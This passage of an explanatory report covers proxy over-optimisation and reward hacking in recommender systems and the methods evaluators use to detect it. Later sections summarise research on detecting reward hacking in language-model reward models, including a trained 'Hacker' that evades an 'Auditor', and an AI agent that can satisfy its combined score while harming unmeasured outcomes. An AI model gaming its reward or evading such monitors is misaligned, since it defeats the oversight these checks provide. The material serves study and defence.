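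As a remedy, the team multiplied a content-farm video's P-Score by a factor between 0 and 1 whenever such videos exceeded a set share of recommendations. Exposure of these videos fell by 9.59%, while watch time and app stay time held steady. The team doesn't state how large the original increase was, so the penalty may have reversed all of it or only a small part.

### Learning from what viewers did

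Kuaishou's next version took some of its rewards from real viewing instead of another model's predictions. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) argues that this avoids reward hacking. Raw viewing time would favour long videos, so the system compares each view with that user's past views of videos of similar length. A one-minute video scores 0.9 if the user watched it for longer than 90% of the videos of about that length in their history. Videos with the top quarter of scores in each training batch receive an advantage of +1, videos that users marked as disliked receive −1, and the rest are ignored.

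The table shows live results from the main app, measured as changes from the first version of OneRec. In the first test, the team varied whose recommendations supplied the viewing data. In the second, it compared this reward with a reward model and with a hybrid of the two.

| Test | Training | App stay time | Videos viewed | Likes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Viewing data from the old system only | +0.165% | −0.901% | −0.186% | −4.982% |
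| 1 | Viewing data including OneRec's own recommendations | +0.227% | +0.716% | +2.897% | +6.392% |
| 2 | Reward model | +0.269% | +0.505% | +6.552% | +15.472% |
| 2 | Viewing data including OneRec's own recommendations | +0.299% | +0.647% | +2.435% | +0.944% |
| 2 | Hybrid | +0.283% | +0.647% | +7.010% | +8.763% |

In the first test, the same reward lowered or raised comments depending on the source of the training data. A reward's side effects therefore depend partly on which recommendations the model learns from.

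In the second test, real feedback beat the reward model on app stay time by 0.03 percentage points in the main app and 0.05 in Lite. Both differences are below Kuaishou's 0.1% threshold. They are also smaller than the difference between the two tests' results for real feedback, although the team describes the setting as the same in both. In Lite, real feedback raised app stay time by 0.353% in one test and 0.213% in the other.

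The reward model did much better on interactions, producing more likes, follows, comments, saves and forwards than real feedback in both apps. The team thinks this is because the reward model combines many objectives, while the feedback reward depends mainly on viewing time. Real feedback can't contain a reward model's prediction errors, but viewing time is still a proxy for satisfaction. The hybrid's results mostly fell between those of the reward model and real feedback. The comparison gives no clear sign that the reward model was being hacked.

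The second test also can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed overall, because all three models had a new architecture that the baseline lacked. The team credits that architecture for the reward-model version's gains over the first OneRec.

### More taps, fewer purchases

Mercari's case is a clearer example of a proxy that damaged the company's own aim. On Mercari, people sell things to one another, often single second-hand items. In *Problem Formulation over Feature Engineering*, Watanabe, Shido and colleagues describe three attempts to improve its home-screen recommendations. One model retrieved 500 items for each user, and a second reordered them and showed up to 50. The researchers trained the second model by ordinary supervised learning, so the case is about the choice of target rather than reinforcement learning.

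The first two versions learned to predict taps. The third learned from a grade for each item: 4 for a purchase within seven days, 3 for a like or a tap on a related item, 2 for opening the full description, 1 for a view of at least three seconds, and 0 otherwise. Each live test compared the reordered list with the retrieval model's own order.

| Version | Sessions with a tap | Purchases per user | Share of users who bought |
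|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts taps | +5.1% | −12.6% | −11.5% |
| Predicts taps, with image and text data | +9.2% | −18.6% | −15.5% |
| Ranks by grade | +17.6% | +19.2% | +21.0% |

Each of the first two tests lasted two weeks, and the three tests had between 2.1 and 2.9 million users per group. The purchase figures count only sales credited to this part of the home screen. Some of the lost buyers may have bought through another part, so Mercari's total sales may have fallen by less.

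Mercari's engineers first suspected that the model had too little information, so they added image and text data. In offline tests, the new version ranked a tapped item first in 25.2% of cases, up from 23.4%. In the live test, the new version brought more taps but even fewer purchases.

Both tap models promoted expensive and worn items. The first showed 35% more items priced at 10,000 yen or above and 48% more in "bad" condition. People still liked the items they saw, but among those who liked one, the share who began a purchase fell from 3.69% to 2.99%. People may tap an odd or expensive item out of curiosity, and labelling every tap as 1 gives those taps the same weight as taps from people who intend to buy.

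Mercari couldn't train on purchases alone, because only 1.28% of the examples led to a purchase within a week, compared with 30.8% that led to a tap. The grades kept the frequent signals but ranked purchases above them. The third version also used a listwise loss called LambdaRank, which compares items from the same session and gives more weight to pairs whose order affects NDCG more.

The retrieval model and the training data also changed before the third test, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of the first two. Watanabe and colleagues therefore trained three models offline on identical data.

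| Trained on | NDCG@10 for taps | NDCG@10 for purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Taps | 0.749 | 0.719 |
| Purchases | 0.700 | 0.775 |
| Grades, with LambdaRank | 0.755 | 0.743 |

The graded model beat the tap model on both measures, which supports the explanation that the target was the problem. Because the grades and the loss were changed together, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

### What companies choose to publish

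Mercari published its two failures alongside the success that followed. A company whose model never recovered would have less reason to write about it, so the published record probably over-represents problems that were later fixed. Kuaishou states in its first OneRec report that the balance of exposure across videos improved, but the table of live results covers only viewing and interactions, so readers can't use it to check whether catalogue diversity rose or fell.

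Outside researchers can also be misled about which algorithm they are studying. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) criticised a well-known experiment on Facebook's feed, published in *Science* in 2023, because its conclusions didn't account for temporary emergency changes. Facebook had made these changes after the 2020 US election to limit the spread of voter-fraud misinformation, so the experiment may have tested an unusually cautious version of the feed.

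### Three causes of the same symptom

Three different processes can fill a feed with material that scores well and serves people badly.

- The model exploits its reward. The score rises, but the company's own aim suffers, as when Mercari gained taps and lost purchases. The company has every reason to fix this once it notices.
- The company's aim differs from its users' interests. The model does what the business wants, such as keeping people in the app, and users get less of what they value. A better reward model would make this worse if it predicted the business objective more accurately.
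- Creators respond to the ranking. The model and the reward stay the same, but people upload more of whatever ranks well, so even a neutral ranking would now have a different catalogue to choose from.

Kuaishou's content farms could have any of three explanations. The P-Score might overrate repackaged clips, viewers might really watch the clips while the company worries about its other creators, or the farms might have learned what OneRec promotes. Watch time held steady when the farms' exposure fell, so viewers didn't depend heavily on them, but that result is consistent with all three explanations.

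An ordinary live test can barely detect the third cause, creators changing what they make in response to the ranking model. A week-long test on 5% of traffic gives them little reason to change. If they do, the effect cancels out when the two groups of users are compared, because both groups choose from the same uploads.

### What people say they want

Audits of Twitter bear mainly on the second cause. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 US users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

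The table gives the difference between the engagement-based list and the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD) of the ratings in the chronological list.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
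| Wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the engagement-based list overall, but preferred the chronological one for political tweets. Twitter's internal tests had found that engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the site, so for political tweets, the ranking that did better on the company's measure was not the one users said they preferred. The engagement objective may not account for the whole difference, because the audit compared a complete ranking system with no ranking.

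The researchers also built a third list from the same tweets by choosing the ten that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based list, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without narrowing the range of views in this way. They chose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement ranking had picked. A real platform would also have to predict people's answers for millions of unrated posts, and those predictions would be a new proxy.

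The audit captured a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also influenced the chronological list, because people tend to follow accounts that it has already shown them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that suggests this influence matters. Working without the platform's help, the researchers randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and tested switching the algorithm on and off separately. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used the site more, moved towards more conservative policy views and, according to a summary from Nature Asia, were more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off changed little, probably in part because people kept following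 the accounts they had found through it.

A newer audit, reported by Petrova (2026) in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, points to a possible mechanism. A team led by Ziv Epstein and Michael Bernstein compared the two feeds of 715 US users with the values those users professed in a survey. The accounts they followed mostly matched their values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts that didn't. Users liked and reposted posts they agreed with, but their replies were less closely tied to their values and may often have been arguments. X's ranking gives replies a lot of weight, so arguing with a post could lead the algorithm to show a user more posts like it. The researchers propose this loop as an explanation but did not test it by changing the weight. The possibility that replies are often arguments is also a reason for caution about the extra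 comments that Kuaishou's reward model produced.

*斯坦福大学研究* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports a response from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. He said the platform had since cut recommendations of rage-inducing posts about tenfold, so the audit may not reflect X's current ranking.

A company may lose money by removing toxic posts. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Stalinski used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen people for six weeks. These people spent less time on those sites, saw fewer adverts and moved some of their time to other social media. A model trained to maximise time or advertising would therefore be rewarded for keeping toxic posts in the feed, and the reward would be working as the business intended.

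### Authors who write for the ranking

Creators' responses are harder to study because they develop slowly and affect everyone. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research has focused too much on whether ranked feeds change readers' minds. People who post also learn from ranking what will spread, and this gradually changes what is available to read. A feed could therefore do serious harm even if experiments found no effect on its readers' opinions. The article is a commentary, so it interprets existing findings and provides no new evidence of how large the effect is.

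Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated the process with language models. They used 20 queries in each of six areas, including shopping, news and debate, with five to ten documents per query. In each of 20 rounds, one model ranked the documents, and a simple classifier picked out the five of 25 features, such as length or the number of statistics, that best distinguished the top tenth. A second model then rewrote about 29% of the other documents to imitate those features, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. A third model judged quality.

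The main measure was the correlation between a document's quality and its similarity to the winning documents' features. It fell in all six areas, by 0.068 on average. The largest fall was for general web documents, from 0.202 to 0.095. Average quality barely changed in several areas and rose in shopping. The correlation can fall without any document getting worse, because a feature no longer distinguishes good documents once it is added to weaker ones. For example, if thorough articles tend to contain many statistics, a ranking can use statistics as a sign of thoroughness, but this stops working when everyone adds them.

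To check whether rewriting alone was responsible, the researchers had documents rewritten to imitate randomly chosen features instead. The correlation hardly changed in shopping and rose slightly in debate. In news it fell by 0.036, about a third of the 0.104 drop under the real ranking, so some of that drop probably came from rewriting.

The effects are small, and the correlations were weak to begin with. In CHASE ("Content Homogenization under rAnking Signal Exploitation"), the documents hardly became more alike. Their average similarity (1 means identical) rose by at most 0.014 in five areas and fell in shopping. The simulated authors also had unusually clear information about what raised a document's rank, whereas real authors have to guess. The ranking model never changed during the simulation, although companies retrain theirs in practice.

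Evidence from real authors is mixed. In Stalinski's experiment, people who saw less toxic material also posted less of it. But they were responding to what they read, and the experiment didn't change how the platforms ranked participants' own posts.

In *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates’ Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026) tested more directly whether engagement influences what candidates post, using over 3.4 million tweets by candidates for the US Congress in 2020 and 2022. Tweets about divisive subjects such as guns, abortion and impeachment drew far more engagement than tweets about the economy or health care. Candidates still wrote mostly about the subjects voters cared about, and those who gained the most engagement from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them.

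Part of the reason seems to be that the extra engagement shrank as candidates posted more on divisive subjects. Ramaswamy and Bailey also suggest that candidates have to answer to voters, which limits how far they will go to get attention. A content farm has no voters, so it may tailor its posts to the ranking much more closely. The study covers only the subjects candidates tweeted about, so it would miss any change in tone, and candidates could have made their tweets angrier on the same subjects.

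## How evaluators detect the damage

No single measurement would have revealed all the problems described so far. The hit rate barely changed during some exposure collapses, and a check of OneRec's five most probable videos missed the invalid ones further down the list. Evaluators therefore combine several measurements, starting with offline checks that need few resources and ending with live tests.

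### A procedure in eight steps

1. Plot the training reward and a held-out accuracy measure at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). If the reward rises while accuracy falls, training has gone too far, and the plot shows roughly when. A single measurement at the end can't do this. Li and colleagues evaluated each model once, after 400 steps, so they could show that exposure had collapsed but not when the collapse began. The plot also reveals nothing about properties that accuracy leaves out.

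2. Compare catalogue, list and rollout diversity with the supervised starting model. Each detects a different kind of narrowing, and without a reference point a figure such as 837 distinct first-ranked items means little. It helps to look at which items disappeared. In one run on Beauty with semantic IDs, the products that lost all their first places had a median popularity at the 81st percentile, compared with the 90th for those that kept some. The losers were still fairly popular products, so a check that looked only at obscure items could have missed the change. Diversity figures don't show whether the variety is any good.

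3. Split accuracy by the popularity of the held-out item and by user group. An overall gain can hide losses among people with less common tastes. It can also come mostly from heavy users. In a live test of LinkedIn's feed, *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) found that time spent rose by 2.38% among daily users and 0.82% among monthly users, with no significant change among new members. Small groups give noisy results, and this step can't find a harmed group that nobody thought to separate.

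4. Measure validity on all samples, before any repair. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) describes a similar trap in live tests that divide a catalogue between groups of users. If a group's share of the catalogue yields too few candidates, the system can fill the gaps with substitutes, which keeps the list at full length while the quality of the matches falls. The paper recommends logging the count before the substitution. For a generative recommender, the equivalent is to switch off constrained decoding for some test requests, since with it the validity rate is always 100%. Valid items may still be out of stock or irrelevant.

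5. Read the generated text, or have another model grade it. A language model can grade thousands of outputs if people check a sample of its verdicts, as LinkedIn's researchers did with their summaries of job seekers. The grader needs the source material too, because an invented discount can read just as well as a real one. Grading can still miss errors that look plausible to both the grader and the people checking it.

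6. Add a run with random rewards, and have the scoring model rank the catalogue directly. If random rewards narrow the recommendations as much as the real ones, the training algorithm or its settings are probably at fault. If the scorer's own rankings are narrow, the recommender may simply be copying them. Li and colleagues ruled out both explanations at their main learning rates. However, updates from random rewards tend to cancel out, so this control may move the model less than a consistent reward would and understate the algorithm's contribution. A run with an exact-match reward is a useful second control.

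7. Train with several random seeds and use paired tests, which compare two models on the same users. McNemar's test looks only at users for whom exactly one model scored a hit, and asks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. NDCG isn't a yes-or-no result, so evaluators use a bootstrap. They draw users at random with replacement, recompute the difference between the models and repeat this many times (2,000 in Li and colleagues' case). On Beauty with semantic IDs, chance could easily explain the change in HR@10 (p ≥ 0.33 in all three runs) but not the fall in NDCG@10 (p ≤ 0.015). All three runs began from the same supervised model, so they don't show how much the results depend on that model.

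8. Run a live test with guardrail metrics, and keep some users on the old model for months. Only this step observes how people respond to the new recommendations. It is slow and expensive, and it can barely detect changes in what creators upload.

### Choosing a checkpoint

In this invented example, a team tests a recommender on 10,000 users, and the model generates 128 candidates per user without constrained decoding.

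| Checkpoint | Reward | HR@10 | Coverage | Distinct first-ranked items | Valid, top 10 | Valid, all 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.42 | 1,000 | 100% | 99% |
| Step 100 | 0.52 | 0.084 | 0.40 | 930 | 100% | 98% |
| Step 200 | 0.61 | 0.085 | 0.30 | 730 | 100% | 93% |
| Step 300 | 0.68 | 0.084 | 0.20 | 450 | 100% | 81% |

Between steps 100 and 300, the reward keeps rising and HR@10 stays flat, while coverage halves. The team's choice depends on its rule.

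| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest reward | Step 300 |
| Highest HR@10 | Step 200 |
| Highest HR@10, if at least 95% of the top 10 are valid | Step 200 |
| Highest HR@10, if at least 95% of all candidates are valid | Step 100 |
| Highest HR@10, if first-ranked items have fallen by less than 30% | Step 200 |
| Highest HR@10, if first-ranked items have fallen by less than 20% | Step 100 |

Step 200 has only ten more hits than step 100, 850 to 840. If 70 users got a hit only at step 200 and 60 only at step 100, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.4, so the difference could easily be chance. If 100 users gained a hit between the starting model and step 100 and 60 lost one, the p-value is about 0.002. The first hundred steps therefore improved the model, and the next two hundred halved coverage with no detectable gain in accuracy.

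### When offline accuracy misleads

Even a model chosen carefully using offline tests can fail to match what users want. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, compared ordinary offline tests with much fuller records of people's preferences. For films, 51 MovieLens users had said how interested they were in watching titles collected from several recommenders. The researchers ranked 97 model configurations by both methods and measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair the same way and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

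The best offline design reached a τ of only 0.29 for finding films of strong interest in the top ten, or agreement on about 65% of pairs. Agreement was better for the top hundred, at 0.43. The two models that did best on the fuller judgements ranked no higher than 22nd and 23rd in the offline tests. No design was best across both datasets and all targets. The study covers conventional recommenders and measures stated interest rather than behaviour in a live test, but it suggests that small differences in offline accuracy are weak grounds for preferring one model.

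Some live outcomes are easier to predict than others. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, trained one model for the German shop OTTO with an adjustable balance between clicks and orders. They tested five settings on five equal groups of users for two weeks, with about 26.5 million impressions in total. A 1% increase in offline recall at 20 came with a 0.9% increase in the click-through rate, but also with a 0.2% decrease in the share of clicks that led to a purchase. Units sold still rose, because the extra clicks outweighed the lower purchase rate. Mercari's tap models showed a similar trade-off, but sales credited to the company's recommendations fell, so a team can't assume that extra clicks will make up for a lower purchase rate.

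Part of the gap between offline and online results comes from the later stages of the system. *PAIR* (2026), a LinkedIn system for retrieving candidates, raised click-through by 7.5%, less than its large offline gain suggested, because a separate ranker decided which candidates people saw. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) similarly reports that offline predictions were less precise for outcomes further from the model's decision. Replaying logged requests predicted almost exactly how often the system would fetch shopping results, but it predicted only the direction of the change in clicks and a rough trend for behaviour over a whole session.

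Other causes are easier to fix. LinkedIn's feed team found numerous bugs in the live system by scoring the same sessions offline and online and comparing the results. The team also found that testing against only a sample of the negative examples inflated offline AUC and made it a worse predictor of live results.

Companies can check their offline measures and launch rules against past experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) used 123 Netflix tests to estimate how much different launch rules would have raised the company's main long-term metric. Netflix adopted a new proxy metric as a result. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) applies the same idea to chat assistants and separately counts the cases where the offline evaluator predicted the wrong direction of change. These errors matter most for over-optimisation because they can lead a team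 to launch a harmful model with confidence.

### Guardrails in live tests

Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent harm to secondary metrics, such as shorter sessions, more crashes or lower retention. Offline evaluation had flagged none of these problems. In *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, Schultzberg attributes the rollbacks to guardrail metrics. The figure covers Spotify's product experiments in general, so it doesn't estimate how often new recommenders do harm.

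Many companies pass a guardrail if the confidence interval for the change includes zero. Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral Is Not Free*, a paper from Meta, point out that this rewards bad experiments, because a test with very few users has a wide interval that nearly always includes zero. They propose calculating the expected loss instead, counting possible harm but giving no credit for possible gains:

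expected loss = s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s)

Here m is the estimated change, s is its standard error, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions. Their policy blocks a launch if the expected loss exceeds 1% of the metric and sends it for review if the loss is between 0.3% and 1%. Two invented tests show how the rules differ.

| Estimated change | Standard error | 95% interval | Interval rule | Expected loss | Expected-loss rule |
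|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | −5.9% to +5.9% | Launch | 1.20% | Block |
| −0.25% | 0.1% | −0.45% to −0.05% | Block | 0.25% | Launch |

Under the interval rule, the team would launch the change it knows almost nothing about and block the one that is almost certainly a small loss. The 1% threshold reproduced all 17 decisions Meta's experts had made in past cases, but only three of those were refusals. When Alcain and colleagues left out each case in turn and reset the threshold using the others, they got one of the three refusals wrong. A simpler rule based on the probability of harm did equally well, because the experiments had similar standard errors.

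A guardrail can prompt human review instead of automatically blocking a change. *AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that propose and test changes to an industrial recommender. The system blocks changes that cause severe declines, refers moderate declines to people and only monitors some other metrics.

Few published live tests report how concentrated the recommendations were. *One Hierarchy, Two Systems* (2026) does so for a 21-day test on a shopping service. Customers' order subtotals rose by 0.31%, while the average popularity of the first item shown fell by 18.1% and blockbusters' share of first places fell by 2.1 percentage points. The names of guardrails can mislead. For example, PAIR's list of guardrails includes "recommendation coverage", which can mean either how much of the catalogue people see or how many requests get any recommendations.

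### Long-term holdouts

Most live tests are too short to observe the outcomes that companies care about. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants agreed that effects rarely change direction over time. In 200 Netflix tests, for example, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months in 95% of cases.

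However, they named changes to content quality as one of three areas where reversals are more common. An engagement reward is most likely to mislead in these areas.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals, including ones against clickbait, from a group's ranking | After one month, impressions up about 0.4% | After two years, overall activity lower |
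| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time down 0.5% | After three months, watch time higher than in the holdout group |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent down | After a year, time spent higher |

A model trained on a few weeks of engagement would have learned to promote clickbait and tabloid videos. Participants thought that published work exaggerates how common reversals are because reversals make better stories, but there is little systematic evidence either way.

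The benefits of diversity can also take time to appear. When YouTube diversified its home page, more users watched at least one video a day, and the effect kept growing during a test of over four months. In *Impatient Bandits* (2025), a recommender that used early signs of long-term interest raised active days over the next 60 days by 7% per impression. Users discovered slightly fewer shows per impression, so a team that judged the recommender by discoveries alone would have rejected it.

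Long tests are an unrepresentative sample, because teams usually stop experiments with very large effects early. The product also changes while a test runs. Netflix deals with this by freezing the recommender for a small group and giving everyone else each improvement as it arrives. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* used one such holdback, which lasted 60 days. It measured concentration by adding up the squares of all titles' shares, a sum that would be 1 if a single title had the entire share. The sum fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays, while viewing hours rose by 0.37%. Such a holdback can detect gradual damage that every individual test missed, but it can't show which change caused it.

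### What Netflix would lose without an item

Play counts can't show whether a popular title is valuable or merely prominent, since viewers might have been just as happy with the next suggestion. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that Netflix uses to estimate what would happen if the recommender replaced an item with the next one it would have recommended.

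The method depends on exploration, in which part of the recommender chooses items partly at random and records the probability of each choice. To estimate what a different policy would have achieved, the program finds visits on which the system happened to make the choice that policy would have made, and divides each result by the recorded probability. A play of a title that had a 10% chance of appearing therefore counts ten times as much as a play of one that was certain to appear. To estimate the effect of removing a film, the program uses visits on which that film was the first choice but the system showed the second choice instead.

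This is hard to do for a whole chain of models, so for these Netflix splits an item's value into two parts:

incremental value = irreplaceability × universality

An item's irreplaceability is how much engagement it adds when it is eligible to appear, and its universality is how often it is eligible. Suppose a documentary adds 0.10 plays per eligible visit and is eligible on 5% of visits, while a comedy adds 0.01 and is eligible on 80%. The comedy adds more plays overall (0.008 per visit against 0.005), but the documentary's irreplaceability is ten times as high.

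Guo and colleagues checked the estimates against 11 live tests in which Netflix removed rows of titles from its home page. The estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the measured losses. In another case, monitoring showed that one item's value had dropped suddenly while similar items stayed stable. Engineers traced the drop to an error in the labels used to train the model.

The framework could help detect a recommender that has narrowed too far, by showing that the items it recommends most are easy to replace. But it provides little information about items that the recommender has stopped showing. If an item's probability is zero, the log contains no results to reweight, and if the probability is tiny, a few visits dominate the estimate. Netflix therefore limits extreme probabilities and requires at least 100 observations per row. If exposure collapsed, the log would lack some of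 the data needed to measure the harm, unless exploration continued separately. The value is also usually measured in engagement, so the estimates share that proxy's faults.

### Detectors inside reward models

Evaluators can't identify reward hacking from the reward alone, because hacked outputs earn high scores by definition. Two teams working on language models have looked for signs of it in the numbers the reward model computes before producing a score.

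Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model, InfoRM, to compress each response into a short internal summary that keeps only what helps predict human preferences. The summaries of hacked responses tend to lie far from those of the supervised model's responses. The team measures how far with the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the supervised model's responses vary little. A program flags a response if fewer than, say, 1% of the supervised model's responses would be expected to lie that far out. A rising share of flagged responses during training is a signal to stop. Hacked responses tended to be outliers for four language models on 15 datasets, but an unusual response isn't necessarily a bad one, and GPT-4 labelled which responses were hacked.

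In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two models against each other. A "Hacker" learns to earn high rewards without being caught, and an "Auditor" learns to recognise the Hacker's tricks from the reward model's activity. The table shows the average scores three methods gave to 500 genuine and 500 hacked responses, all with high rewards.

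| Method | Genuine | Hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

Reading the text worked fairly well, but the Auditor did better, with error rates between 4.4% and 8.6% depending on the task and the kind of error. Even so, if only 1% of outputs are hacked, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of genuine outputs will raise mostly false alarms. The Auditor was also much less reliable on kinds of hacking it hadn't been trained to detect. Auditors trained to detect flattery or excessive length did little better than chance at detecting cheating on programming tests.

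Neither team tested its detector on a ranking model. The closest match would be a recommender that writes text for a learned reward model, such as the systems that describe job seekers or live streams. An exact-match reward has no internal activity to examine. SASRec does, but checking its recommendations one at a time would probably miss an exposure collapse, because a bestseller is a normal recommendation for any one user and the problem appears only when thousands of users get the same one.

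### Measures that disagree

Even two measures of catalogue diversity can move in opposite directions for the same model. In Li and colleagues' exact-match run on Sports with semantic IDs, the number of distinct first-ranked items fell slightly, but coverage of the top ten rose from 0.269 to 0.304. This can happen when first places become more concentrated while the other nine become more varied. The right measure depends on the product. The diversity of first places matters most for an app that plays one video at a time, while coverage matters more for a shop that shows ten items at once.

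Nobody has established how much diversity is enough. The supervised starting model is a convenient reference, but it learned from a log that an earlier recommender helped create, so it may already be too narrow. The 30% threshold for exposure collapse is a convention, and in the invented example above, moving it to 20% changes which checkpoint is chosen. A team can make the threshold less arbitrary by fixing it before training and publishing the figures alongside the verdict. Live tests can show whether more variety helps, as it did on YouTube's home page.

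### False alarms

The more metrics a team watches, the more likely one is to move by chance. With 20 independent metrics and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The usual remedy is to make every test stricter. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* explains that this remedy assumes the team will launch if any metric improves, whereas a team with guardrails launches only if none of them fails.

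Suppose each guardrail requires positive evidence that a metric hasn't fallen by more than an agreed margin. Adding guardrails then can't make it easier to launch a harmful model, so the tests don't need to be stricter. But it does make harmless models more likely to be rejected. If a harmless model has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has only a 35% chance of passing them all. Larger tests, fewer guardrails or human review of borderline cases would help.

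Chance is less likely to explain the largest offline effects. On Sports with semantic IDs, the collaborative reward reduced the number of distinct first-ranked items by 671. Where Li and colleagues report the standard deviation across repeated runs, it is at most 50 items.

### When a check becomes a target

Any metric used to select models can become a new proxy. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that proposes recommendation strategies and learns from their live results. The agent combines gains in the main metrics and losses in the guardrails into one score, then searches for strategies that raise that score. The penalty for guardrail losses discourages strategies that cause them, but the agent can still choose strategies that harm anything the score leaves out.

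The same thing can happen without an agent. Alcain and colleagues warn of a "'Safe' Winner's Curse", in which teams keep adjusting a change until it passes by luck. If a harmful change has a 20% chance of passing each test, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave an example of deliberate gaming. If activity on day seven has predicted long-term use, a team can raise that activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but it then stops being a good predictor.

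One defence is to leave some metrics out of model selection and check them only before a launch or at the end of a long holdout. The concentration measures in the Netflix holdback worked this way because the company doesn't optimise for them, so their improvement is better evidence than a similar improvement in a measure in the reward. Held-back metrics become less reliable with use, though, because each time a team rejects a model over one, it selects for models that do well on that metric.

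User surveys provide evidence that is not available from clicks and viewing time, as Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter showed. But few people answer surveys, and those who do may differ from other users. Surveys work best as an occasional check rather than as a training reward, because a reward based on predicted answers would be another proxy.
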